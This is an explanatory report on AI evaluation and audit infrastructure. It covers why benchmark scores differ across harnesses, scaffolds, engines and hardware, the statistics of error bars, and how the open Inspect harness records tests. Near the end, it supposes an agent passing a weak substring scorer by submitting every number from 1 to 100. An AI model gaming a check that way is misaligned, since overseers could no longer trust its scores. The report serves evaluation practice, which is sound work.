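# Shared audit formats and open evaluation tools for AI systems, and how public bodies could maintain them

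## What evaluation tools and audit formats are

An evaluation of an AI system is a test with a fixed procedure and a scoring rule. AI developers, universities, government institutes and customers run such tests to learn what a system can do and where it fails. The software they use sends questions to a model, collects the answers and scores them. An audit is a broader assessment in which someone other than the developer checks the system, or the developer's claims about it, against stated criteria and reports the findings.

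Most testing programs store results in their own format, and audit reports have no standard layout. Readers often cannot tell whether scores from two testers are comparable, let alone rerun the tests. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2026 alongside a draft guide for testers.

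A benchmark is a published set of test items with a way to score them, but terminology varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and notes that other people call the same thing a benchmark. This guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union.

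### One result from start to finish

In late November 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests AI agents, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. About a week later, the model's score was 95%, although nobody had retrained it.

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent, meaning a model that uses tools over many steps, can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. Each test item is a paper with questions about its results. *CORE-Bench* (2024) gives this example: "Report the test accuracy of the neural network after epoch 10." The hard version had 45 items, one of which stopped working when the link to its dataset broke. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) introduced version 1.1, with 39 items selected from the original 45 and 27 new candidates. Two people who cite "CORE-Bench" without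 a version number may therefore be referring to different sets of questions.

An evaluation harness is the software that runs a test, and it turns each test item into a prompt. Agents have another layer of code, the agent scaffold, which gives the model its tools, memory and repeated turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together. Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness", and Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) because practitioners could not agree on how to use either word.

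The exact prompt and the model's settings often disappear at this point. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) put results from 31 formats into one schema, a formal list of the fields that a record may or must contain. Averaged across the formats, only 23% of entries gave the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The service that ran the model was missing or marked as unknown in 98% of all entries.

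The agent then installs the paper's software, runs the code and writes its answers into a file. A harness can save all of this in an evaluation log, which contains the settings, outputs and scores of one run. The prompt, output and score for each item are called item-level data. Every run produces these data, but testers routinely discard them after calculating an average, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), so other researchers cannot use them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fitted a statistical model across many benchmarks and had to use averages because item-level data were unavailable for many of them.

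CORE-Bench ran each paper's code three times and accepted an answer if it fell within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next run's result 95% of the time. The textbook formula for such an interval is x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n), where x̄ is the mean of the n runs, s is their standard deviation and t is a constant (about 4.30 for three runs). If all three runs give the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. In one case the expected answer was "96.124991…" and the grader marked "96.12" as wrong. This fault could in principle affect most of the benchmark's 181 questions, because only 17 had answers that vary between runs.

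Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn against confusing a criterion with the metric used to measure it. Here the criterion was that the agent had reproduced the paper's result, and the metric was a match within the interval. Someone who sees only the final score cannot tell when one is met without the other.

Opus 4.5 passed 19 of the 45 CORE-Bench tasks (42%), but that average doesn't show which tasks it failed or why. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the model in a different scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code, and it passed 35 tasks (78%). He also found grading errors. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the leaderboard team checked the answers by hand, marked eight affected tasks as correct, removed the task with the dead link and arrived at 95%. Adding eight passes to 35 gives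 43, but the team reports two failures among the remaining 44 tasks, which leaves 42 passes. Perhaps one of the eight had already counted as a pass. A list of the old and new grades for each task would show whether that explains the difference.

The score then goes into a table. The public page for the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard is more informative than most: it lists the scaffold, the model, the accuracy, the cost, the number of runs and a link to encrypted logs. Opus 4.5 appears in five rows, with scores from 31% to 78%, and the hand-checked score of 95.5% is in brackets beside the highest. Each row is based on a single run. The leaderboard team remarks that most published results leave out the scaffold. Tables also tend to leave out uncertainty. On version 1.1, the best agent solved all 39 items, but the uncertainty range around its 100% score still extends down to 91%.

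Finally, someone acts on the score. The leaderboard team had kept back a private set of papers, to open once an agent passed 80%. Repairing the grading raised the score from 78% to 95%, which led the team to open the set and declare the benchmark solved. Companies and governments use scores more cautiously. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or had decided against them. They found that a low score could stop a deployment but a high score did not guarantee one, and that people in product and policy jobs often considered benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. Those doubts are reasonable, because a score doesn't show how limited the test was. CORE-Bench, for example, contains only code that runs in under 45 minutes and asks for a few results from each paper, which a reader can't tell from the 95% figure.

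### What an audit adds

When the leaderboard team confirmed one number about one model, it was doing verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or characterising a system or the organisation behind it. An audit, which may use both, is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims so that outsiders can rely on the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced developers to have deep access to non-public information.

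They argue for going beyond test scores because risk does not come from models alone. A thief can copy a model that passed every test, and a company can do harm with a system it uses only internally. They call mistaking a tested part for the whole an "abstraction error". An auditor who examined the 95% would want to know whether customers get the same model and scaffold, whether the developer had trained on the test questions, and who had an interest in the outcome. The last question matters even in this friendly case, because the leaderboard credits the winning submission to Carlini by name and does not mention that Carlini's employer built the model. The result is neither purely first-party (reported by the developer) nor purely third-party (reported by an independent tester).

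An audit format is a schema for the whole audit, with fields for the scope, the auditor's access, the methods, the evidence, the findings and the auditor's interests. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from a US Commerce Department agency, states that audits should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations, ideally by methods that others can replicate. It also reports a warning from people who commented on the policy that audits can become box-ticking or "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look sound. A common format doesn't prevent this by itself, because an auditor can fill in every field and still have asked the wrong questions.

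### Three degrees of interoperability

Tools are interoperable when each can use the other's results with the same meaning. People use the word for achievements of very different difficulty.

The easiest requirement to meet is that two programs can read the same file. A score in a research paper's PDF doesn't meet it, because papers arrange their tables differently and software cannot reliably extract the number. Logs from two harnesses don't meet it either if one stores its score under "accuracy" and the other under "acc", and neither program recognises the other's label. A converter fixes this. Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for three widely used harnesses, including Inspect, the open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute.

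Even when programs can read each other's files, the same field may mean different things in each. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. A tool calculates it by dividing the model's total prediction loss over the text (L) by the length of the text (N) and taking the exponential, e^(L/N). Some scripts measure length in tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and others in words. Batzner and colleagues show that for the model Llama-2-7B, the same total loss gives 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. No fixed factor converts one into the other, because the ratio of tokens to words varies. The Llama-2-7B figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word, while those for another model, OPT-6.7B, are 10.86 and 12.29, which imply about 1.05. A schema with a "perplexity" field therefore also needs a field for the unit of length before the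 scores can be compared.

The hardest part is getting two tools to run the same test in the same way. Batzner and colleagues reran tests from HELM, Stanford University's harness, with HELM's own recipes. On one test, which asks whether two product listings describe the same product, their run and the official run shared no items. A change in row order somewhere in the data-processing software had altered which examples the harness picked. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared HELM's results with those of a second set of tools, item by item. The results agreed closely on some benchmarks, including a well-known set of school mathematics problems, but differed substantially on others.

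A shared schema can expose a mismatch of this kind but cannot prevent it. Prevention takes shared code with fixed versions of everything it depends on, which is a much larger commitment than a file format. Testers also don't always want identical runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that scoring should always be the same across models, but that prompts and settings may have to differ when testers want to find the best a model can do. On CORE-Bench, the Claude Code scaffold raised Opus 4.5 from 42% to 78% but lowered the older Opus 4.1 from 51% to 42%, so no single scaffold would have been fair to both. A standard has to allow such choices and require testers to record them.

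### Why this is public infrastructure

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and the provider cannot easily keep anyone out. Free file formats and open-source harnesses both fit this definition. Developers, regulators, buyers and researchers all need them, yet "no single entity has sufficient incentive to build it alone", as Batzner and colleagues write of evaluation infrastructure. Whoever funds the work gets the same benefit as those who wait for someone else to do it. Without shared results, evaluators may have to repeat one another's runs. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating only the runs already in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding tests of agents, which cost more. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes the effort of curating and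 updating item-level data as prohibitive for any one research group.

Many organisations have already built evaluation tools. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) lists shared ones from Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Stanford and MLCommons alongside government efforts, and several companies sell testing software. A firm that has to test its own product has enough reason to write a test harness, but much less reason to make its logs readable to a regulator or a rival, or to keep old tests working for outsiders. Thirty-one formats are roughly what one would expect from many builders with private motives. Agreement and upkeep are therefore scarcer than code. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that governments fund the most demanding test suites as they fund other scientific measurement, with legal insulation from the companies whose systems the suites measure.

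This infrastructure has four parts: the tools that run tests, the records of results, the audit reports, and the institutions that maintain the other three. A record can contain only what the tool saved, so if a harness never stored the scaffold's name, a schema can't recover it. An audit report that cites a score is only as checkable as the record behind it. The institutions need the audit reports because auditors discover which fields stay empty and which tests no longer distinguish between systems.

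Such an institution also needs continuing access to the systems it tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on arrangements such as who controls the computing power, data, funding and access to models, and for how long. Kenya got access by taking part in a joint test of AI agents, and the public record gives no terms for how long that access lasts or how it might be renewed. A tester in that position cannot count on repeating the test the next year, but maintaining a test consists largely of rerunning it to find problems such as a dead link to a dataset.

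## Why the same test gives different scores

In 2023 Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on the MMLU benchmark under one harness and 48.8% under another. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each. The model is now obsolete, and programmers have since changed the harness that gave the lower score. The case is still useful because Hugging Face, whose public leaderboard showed the lower score, traced the gap to the wording of the prompt and the scoring rule. Scores can also differ because of units, data versions, the software that runs the model, an agent's scaffold, the computer's limits and chance.

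### Prompts and scoring code

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs: the original code from the benchmark's creators at UC Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. Their prompts were nearly the same, but only HELM and EleutherAI's harness put "Question:" before each question. EleutherAI's harness also added "Choices:" and left out an opening line that named the subject.

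The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared only the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and counted the most probable letter as its answer. HELM took the model's most likely next token from the whole vocabulary. If that token was something other than the right letter, such as "Zygote", the model got no credit, even if it had ranked the right letter above the other three. EleutherAI's harness compared entire answers, each made up of the letter and its text, by adding up the logarithms of their token probabilities. Programmers can choose to divide each sum by the answer's length, which can also change the score.

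LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% under HELM and 63.6% under the original code, so scoring entire answers probably caused most of the drop to 48.8% under EleutherAI's harness. But Hugging Face changed the prompt and the scoring rule together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. There is also no fixed conversion between the harnesses' scores, since the weaker model GPT-NeoX-20B rose from 25.6% under HELM to 33.3% under EleutherAI's harness. LLaMA 65B beat Falcon-40B by 6.6 points under HELM and lost to it by 3.9 points under EleutherAI's harness, so a buyer's choice between the two would have depended on which harness the tester used.

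Contributors to EleutherAI's harness then rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code. The fix was sensible, but an MMLU score credited to the harness without a version number could now come from at least two different tests.

Recent models are still sensitive to wording, as LLaMA was. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 recent models. It reports that agents often cope well with a failed connection or a malformed response, yet fail when someone rewords the same request.

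### Units

Two scores can differ even when the model's behaviour is identical. The two perplexities of Llama-2-7B, 5.4687 per token and 8.7939 per word, come from the same total loss on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia text, according to Batzner and colleagues. Call that loss L, the number of tokens T and the number of words W. Then:

- perplexity per token = e^(L/T) = 5.4687, so L/T = ln 5.4687 ≈ 1.699
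- perplexity per word = e^(L/W) = 8.7939, so L/W = ln 8.7939 ≈ 2.174

Dividing the second logarithm by the first cancels L and leaves T/W = 2.174/1.699 ≈ 1.28, the number of tokens per word. The whole gap between 5.47 and 8.79 therefore comes from how the model's tokenizer splits the text, not from how well the model predicts it.

The unit matters most when someone compares two models. OPT-6.7B's perplexity is about twice Llama-2-7B's per token (10.86 against 5.47), but only 1.4 times as high per word (12.29 against 8.79). Llama's tokenizer splits the same text into more pieces, which spreads the loss over more tokens and lowers the per-token figure. Researchers often use WikiText perplexity to check how much compression damaged a model, and either unit works there because both versions use the same tokenizer. Perplexity per word or per byte is safer for comparing different models.

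The derivation also assumes that L is the same in both calculations, which it may not be, because the two figures come from different programs. A record that included L, T and W would let a reader check this and convert either figure into the other.

### Data versions

Batzner and colleagues reran HELM's tests on three older open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B), using fourteen benchmarks, and converted the official and local results into one schema. They then matched the test items by a hash of their content, a short fingerprint calculated from the prompt and its first correct answer. They counted two scores as equal if they differed by no more than a billionth.

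Three models and fourteen benchmarks make 42 comparisons, of which 39 succeeded. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, the product-listing test on which the two runs shared no items, even though both had 1,000 items with identical ID numbers. HELM's code builds a table of candidate pairs, draws a sample with a fixed random seed and numbers the items by position. A newer version of pandas, a widely used data-processing library, ordered the rows differently, so the same seed picked different pairs. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running the code with both versions of the library. The old version reproduced the official items, and the new one reproduced the ones in their own run. If they had matched the results by ID number, they would have compared answers to 1,000 pairs of unrelated questions without getting an error message.

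Maintainers also change tests on purpose. Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks and checks the results with code. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, although the benchmark's creators had reviewed the tasks carefully before release. In one database task, the grading code required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed after the release.

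In the repaired version, 2.1, the scores of 19 agents changed by up to 12 percentage points and their places on the leaderboard by up to three. The order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Most of the change came from five tasks whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50% once the grading was fixed, because the old grading code had often rejected valid solutions. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the new version. A mix of versions is probably good enough for judging which agents are broadly stronger, but a threshold such as "above 60%" means something different in each version.

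Terminal-Bench 4.0 (2026) uses version numbers to show users what to do with old results. If the first number changes, they must run the test again, because the tasks or the agent's environment changed. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the old outputs. If the third changes, the old scores still hold. This is an excellent convention and takes almost no effort, but regrading works only for testers who kept the outputs.

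### Serving software

A model's weights are a file of numbers, which a program called an inference engine loads to generate text. Batzner and colleagues saw the engine affect scores on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a HELM test of logical reasoning. The official outputs for Pythia-6.9B were all empty and scored zero, while the local outputs for the same prompts contained text and scored low but above zero. Under HELM's recipe, the software stops at the first line break. In the official run, the model started each answer with one, so the software cut off everything. HELM had apparently sent the official requests to a hosting company, Together.ai, whereas the local run used Hugging Face's own library.

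The shared schema showed the empty outputs but not their cause. Batzner and colleagues found the cause in HELM's lower-level run files and source code, material that most testers never publish.

Engines can also change scores without any such accident. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a study by Pape and colleagues that kept the weights, prompts, settings, numerical precision and hardware fixed and changed only the engine. One model's accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, varied by 16.6 points across five engines. In safety tests, the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points. Some of the variation came from default settings that a tester could correct, and the rest came from arithmetic shortcuts that engines use to serve many users quickly. Only about 36% of the papers that ran models locally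 and released no code named the engine.

Model rankings often stay the same across engines, even though one model's scores on one test spread over 16.6 points. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared engines with a reference engine and found that the models kept the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, mostly because their scores were far apart to begin with. It also found that engines often disagreed on far more items than the averages suggested. If a new engine turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, twenty items change but the average stays the same, so only item-level data show the difference.

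The engine's effect on scores is hard to isolate completely. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) describes an experiment that used the same precision and hardware throughout, but one of the engines, Ollama, downloads its own copy of the model in a different file format. Differences in Ollama's scores may therefore come from the engine or from the file.

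Customers who rent a model over the internet know even less about what they are testing. According to *Token Arena* (2026), 20 or more companies commonly serve the same open model, often at several levels of numerical precision and sometimes without disclosing which. A tester therefore can't tell from the model's name alone what was measured. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that differences in setup and access make it hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark. The Decoder, a news site, reported on Epoch AI's tests and attributed the widest swings in scores to the choice of provider.

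### Agent scaffolds

When testing an agent, the tester also chooses the scaffold. Batzner and colleagues collected results from CORE-Bench and from CocoaBench, a test of general digital agents, for the same models in different scaffolds. Costs are for the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | Codex | 45.1% | $111 |
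| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 45.1% | $166 |
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | Cocoa Agent | 36.6% | $342 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412 |

Codex and OpenClaw tie on accuracy, but OpenClaw costs 50% more and takes about a third longer per task (502 seconds against 378). A table that reported only accuracy would not show these differences. Cocoa Agent costs three times as much as Codex and solves fewer tasks. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code was the cheaper scaffold for both models, whether it raised or lowered their accuracy.

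Other benchmarks show effects of a similar size. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, as The Decoder reported.

### Hardware and time limits

Some of the difference in scores between scaffolds comes from time limits. With the standard limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple scaffold. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the limits by up to 32 times, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of the gap had arisen because Terminus-2 was slower, and tasks unfinished at the standard time limit counted as failures.

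Time limits also affected the other agents. More than half of all failed attempts ended because time ran out. The share was 68% for Claude Code and 18% for Google's Gemini CLI, but the two ran different models, so the scaffolds may not explain the difference. A record that marks both wrong answers and timeouts as "failed" omits the information that would explain such gaps.

Memory has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six hardware settings, with everything else held constant. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the recommended resources and killed it as soon as it used more. The model scored 6 points higher under the loosest setting, which had no cap.

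As resources rose to about three times the recommended level, crashes unrelated to the model fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score barely moved because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, because the additional memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before. In one statistical task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of software packages, which used up all the memory before they had written any of their solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

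Anthropic found that the effect ran in the same direction across its own models, but it did not rigorously test other companies' models. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

No setting for these limits is neutral. A company that needs a quick fix cares about speed, while a government institute may want to know the most a model can do regardless of speed. Buchanan and colleagues propose setting the limits at least high enough that the benchmark's own reference solution needs no more than two-thirds of the available resources. Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed Anthropic's method and gave every task eight hours, which the leading models rarely use up. Either approach is defensible if the limits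 appear beside the score.

### Chance

Even with all of these things fixed, a score remains an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

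On a 200-item test, model A might score 70% and model B 75%, with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.1 points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 4.5 points. Statisticians conventionally call a gap significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Here the 5-point gap is about 1.1 times its standard error, so the result is quite compatible with two equally good models.

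That calculation treats A and B as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answered the same questions, and a paired comparison makes use of this. Suppose B alone solved 20 items, A alone solved 10, both solved 130 and neither solved 40. The 170 items on which they agree contribute nothing to the gap. Give each item a difference of +1, −1 or 0. The average difference is 10/200, or 0.05, and its standard error is:

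√((30/200 − 0.05²)/200) ≈ 0.027

The gap is still 5 points, but its standard error is now 2.7. The ratio is therefore about 1.84, closer to the threshold of 1.96 but still below it. With the same proportions, a paired comparison would reach the threshold at about 227 items and an unpaired one at about 611. Having item-level data therefore helps roughly as much here as making the test almost three times as long.

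The two averages can't replace those data, because they don't show how many items A or B alone solved. Scores of 70% and 75% are also possible if B alone solved 10 items and A alone solved none. The standard error is then 1.5 points, and the gap is clearly significant. If B alone solved 60 items and A alone solved 50, the scores are the same, but the standard error is 5.2 points and the gap is not significant.

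Applied to CORE-Bench's 45 tasks, the formula gives an unpaired standard error of about 10 points for the difference between the two Opus 4.1 scores. The model's 9-point advantage in CORE-Agent could therefore easily be luck, though the 36-point advantage of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code is unlikely to be. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, which gives LLaMA 65B a standard error of only 0.4 points, yet the choice of harness moved its score by 15 points. The standard error covers only chance variation in the questions and answers, so it doesn't account for a different prompt or scoring rule.

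The basic formula understates the error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error he calculated was three times as large. Using a second model as a judge to grade answers adds another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small in two applications, once variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt was included. The correct error bars were therefore two to three times as wide.

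Models also give different answers to the same question in different runs. In the HELM re-run, official and local scores on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, agreed in about 92% of cases for all three models. This is roughly the rate to expect, because the recipe called for random sampling. If a model has a probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 4% this comes to 92%, and when the runs agree, it is almost always because the model is wrong both times. Real items vary in difficulty, which raises agreement further. When most answers are wrong, a high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a test is stable.

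For agents, small differences grow over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The lowest and highest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. One configuration scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% even at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model's output fully predictable. Inference engines split up and round their calculations differently from run to run, and one changed token early in an attempt can lead the agent to a different solution. If a company runs its new model once and announces an improvement of 2 points, the difference may be random variation.

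Averaging repeated runs reduces this part of the error, but not the part that comes from having a limited set of questions. In Miller's example, with question difficulty spread evenly, two runs cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons, variation between runs is typically larger than variation between questions, so pairing and averaging together are especially effective. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest detectable gap between two typical models falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

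Princeton University gives another reason for repeated runs. A single run can't distinguish an agent that fails the same tasks every time, which its owner can plan around, from one with the same average score that fails unpredictably.

These statistical methods are not new. Part of the obstacle to using them is converting data between formats. *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for paired comparisons, notes that existing statistical packages do not read the output of HELM or EleutherAI's harness directly.

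### Two meanings of accuracy

Whether chance in the selection of questions matters depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

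Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different error bars. The questions are fixed for benchmark accuracy, so only the variation between runs counts, and the standard formula overstates the uncertainty. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, but the interval is wider because another set of questions could have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, a summary for general readers, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, even on the same data. If a tester reports only "accuracy", readers can't tell which kind is meant.

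Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other sciences. In its simplest form it gives each AI model a capability a and each question an easiness d, and relates them to the probability p of a correct answer:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + d

A model with capability a = 1 has a 73% chance of answering an average question (d = 0) correctly and a 27% chance for a hard one (d = −2). The method treats the values of d as draws from a distribution representing the larger population of possible questions. It estimates that distribution and the models' capabilities from their answers.

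They tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual version of MMLU). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages, but the intervals were often narrower. The method also showed that the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on logical fallacies. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same fallacy question varied more from run to run.

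The additional precision depends on assuming that the equation and the distribution of difficulty fit the data. NIST says that testers can check some of this, and a poor fit may reveal a badly designed benchmark. The assumption that the questions represent a larger population, which Miller's simpler formulas also require, is harder to check. Nobody draws benchmark questions at random from all possible questions. Generalized accuracy on CORE-Bench, for example, would at best describe performance on other papers with fast-running code. Requiring testers to name the population they have in mind would still be an improvement.

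### What a record must hold

To explain a difference between two scores, a reader needs the following facts about each:

- the exact version of the model, its numerical precision, and the engine or hosting company that ran it
- the full text of the prompts, including any worked examples and their order
- the temperature, the limit on output length and any text that makes the software stop
- the version of the benchmark, with a hash of each item's content as well as its ID number
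- the version of the harness and of the libraries it depends on
- the scoring rule and, if a model graded the answers, that model's name and prompt
- the unit of the metric and the totals behind it
- for agents, the scaffold and its version, the cost, the time limit, and both the guaranteed memory and the amount at which the system kills a task
- the raw output and score for every item in every run, with timeouts and crashes marked separately from wrong answers
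- the number of runs, which items belong together, and whether the error bar describes benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy

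## How an open evaluation harness works

A harness can save most of the facts on that list automatically, and what it doesn't save is usually lost when the run ends. Inspect is a good harness to study because its code is open and its log is unusually detailed. The UK AI Security Institute released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU site about public-sector software, Inspect has an MIT licence, so anyone may use and change the code free of charge.

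### One small test

UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the guide to the software, describes a test as a dataset, a solver that produces answers and a scorer that grades them. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can find a fact in a data file. The dataset, `orders.json`, has a single item:

```json
[{"input": "How many orders in orders.csv came from Norway? Submit only the number.",
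  "target": "17",
  "files": {"orders.csv": "orders.csv"}}]
```

The test itself is short (without its import lines):

```python
@task
def count_orders():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("orders.json"),
        solver=react(
            prompt="Use the files on this computer to answer.",
            tools=[bash()],
            attempts=3,
        ),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
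        message_limit=30,
    )
```

| Line | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `dataset` | the question, the right answer and the file | which edition of the dataset, if someone changes it later |
| `solver=react(...)` | the scaffold: the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats | changes to `react()` in later versions of Inspect |
| `prompt` | the general instruction | nothing, apart from text that the scaffold adds |
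| `tools` | the agent may run shell commands | which programs the container offers |
| `attempts` | the agent may try again twice after a wrong answer | whether readers of the score know this |
| `scorer` | an answer passes if it contains "17" | whether that is a good rule |
| `sandbox` | commands run in an isolated container | the container's contents, which a separate file defines |
| `message_limit` | the conversation stops at 30 messages | limits on time and cost |

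The tester chooses the model and the number of repeats when starting the run:

`inspect eval count_orders.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna --epochs 5`

Inspect starts a container, copies `orders.csv` into it, and sends the model the question and a description of the shell tool. The model might call the tool with `grep -c Norway orders.csv`, which counts the lines containing "Norway". Inspect runs the command in the container and returns the output. The model submits "17", and the scorer marks it correct.

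With five repeats, the scores might be 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Inspect averages them to 0.8 for this question, then calculates the accuracy and standard error across all questions. This dataset has only one question, so its standard error would be meaningless.

The test runs, but it is a poor test. The scorer would also pass "117", because it contains "17", and an agent could pass by submitting every number from 1 to 100. Requiring an exact match would prevent both but would fail a correct answer such as "17 orders". The line `attempts=3` also changes what the score means. If an agent has a 50% chance on each independent try, it has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of succeeding within three. A results table that gives only "accuracy" doesn't show whether the figure is the success rate for one try or for three.

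Free-text answers often need a model to grade them. In Inspect's standard model-graded scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another grader. This default is convenient for trying out a test but bad for comparing two models, because a different grader scores each one.

### The log

Inspect writes one log for each task it runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* and its more technical *inspect_ai.log* list the log's main fields. Inspect calls a test item a "sample".

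| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `version` | version of the file format, currently 2 |
| `status` | started, success, cancelled or error |
| `eval` | task, dataset, model, settings, code revision and package versions |
| `plan` | the solvers and the settings for generating text |
| `results` | sample counts and overall scores |
| `stats` | start and end times, and tokens used |
| `error` | the error that stopped the run, if there was one |
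| `samples` | input, target, messages, output, scores, events, timing and errors for every item and repeat |
| `reductions` | each item's score after combining its repeats |
| `tags`, `metadata` | labels and notes |
| `log_updates` | later changes to the labels and notes, with author and reason |
| `config_updates` | settings that someone changed during the run |
| `invalidated` | whether anyone has marked samples as invalid |

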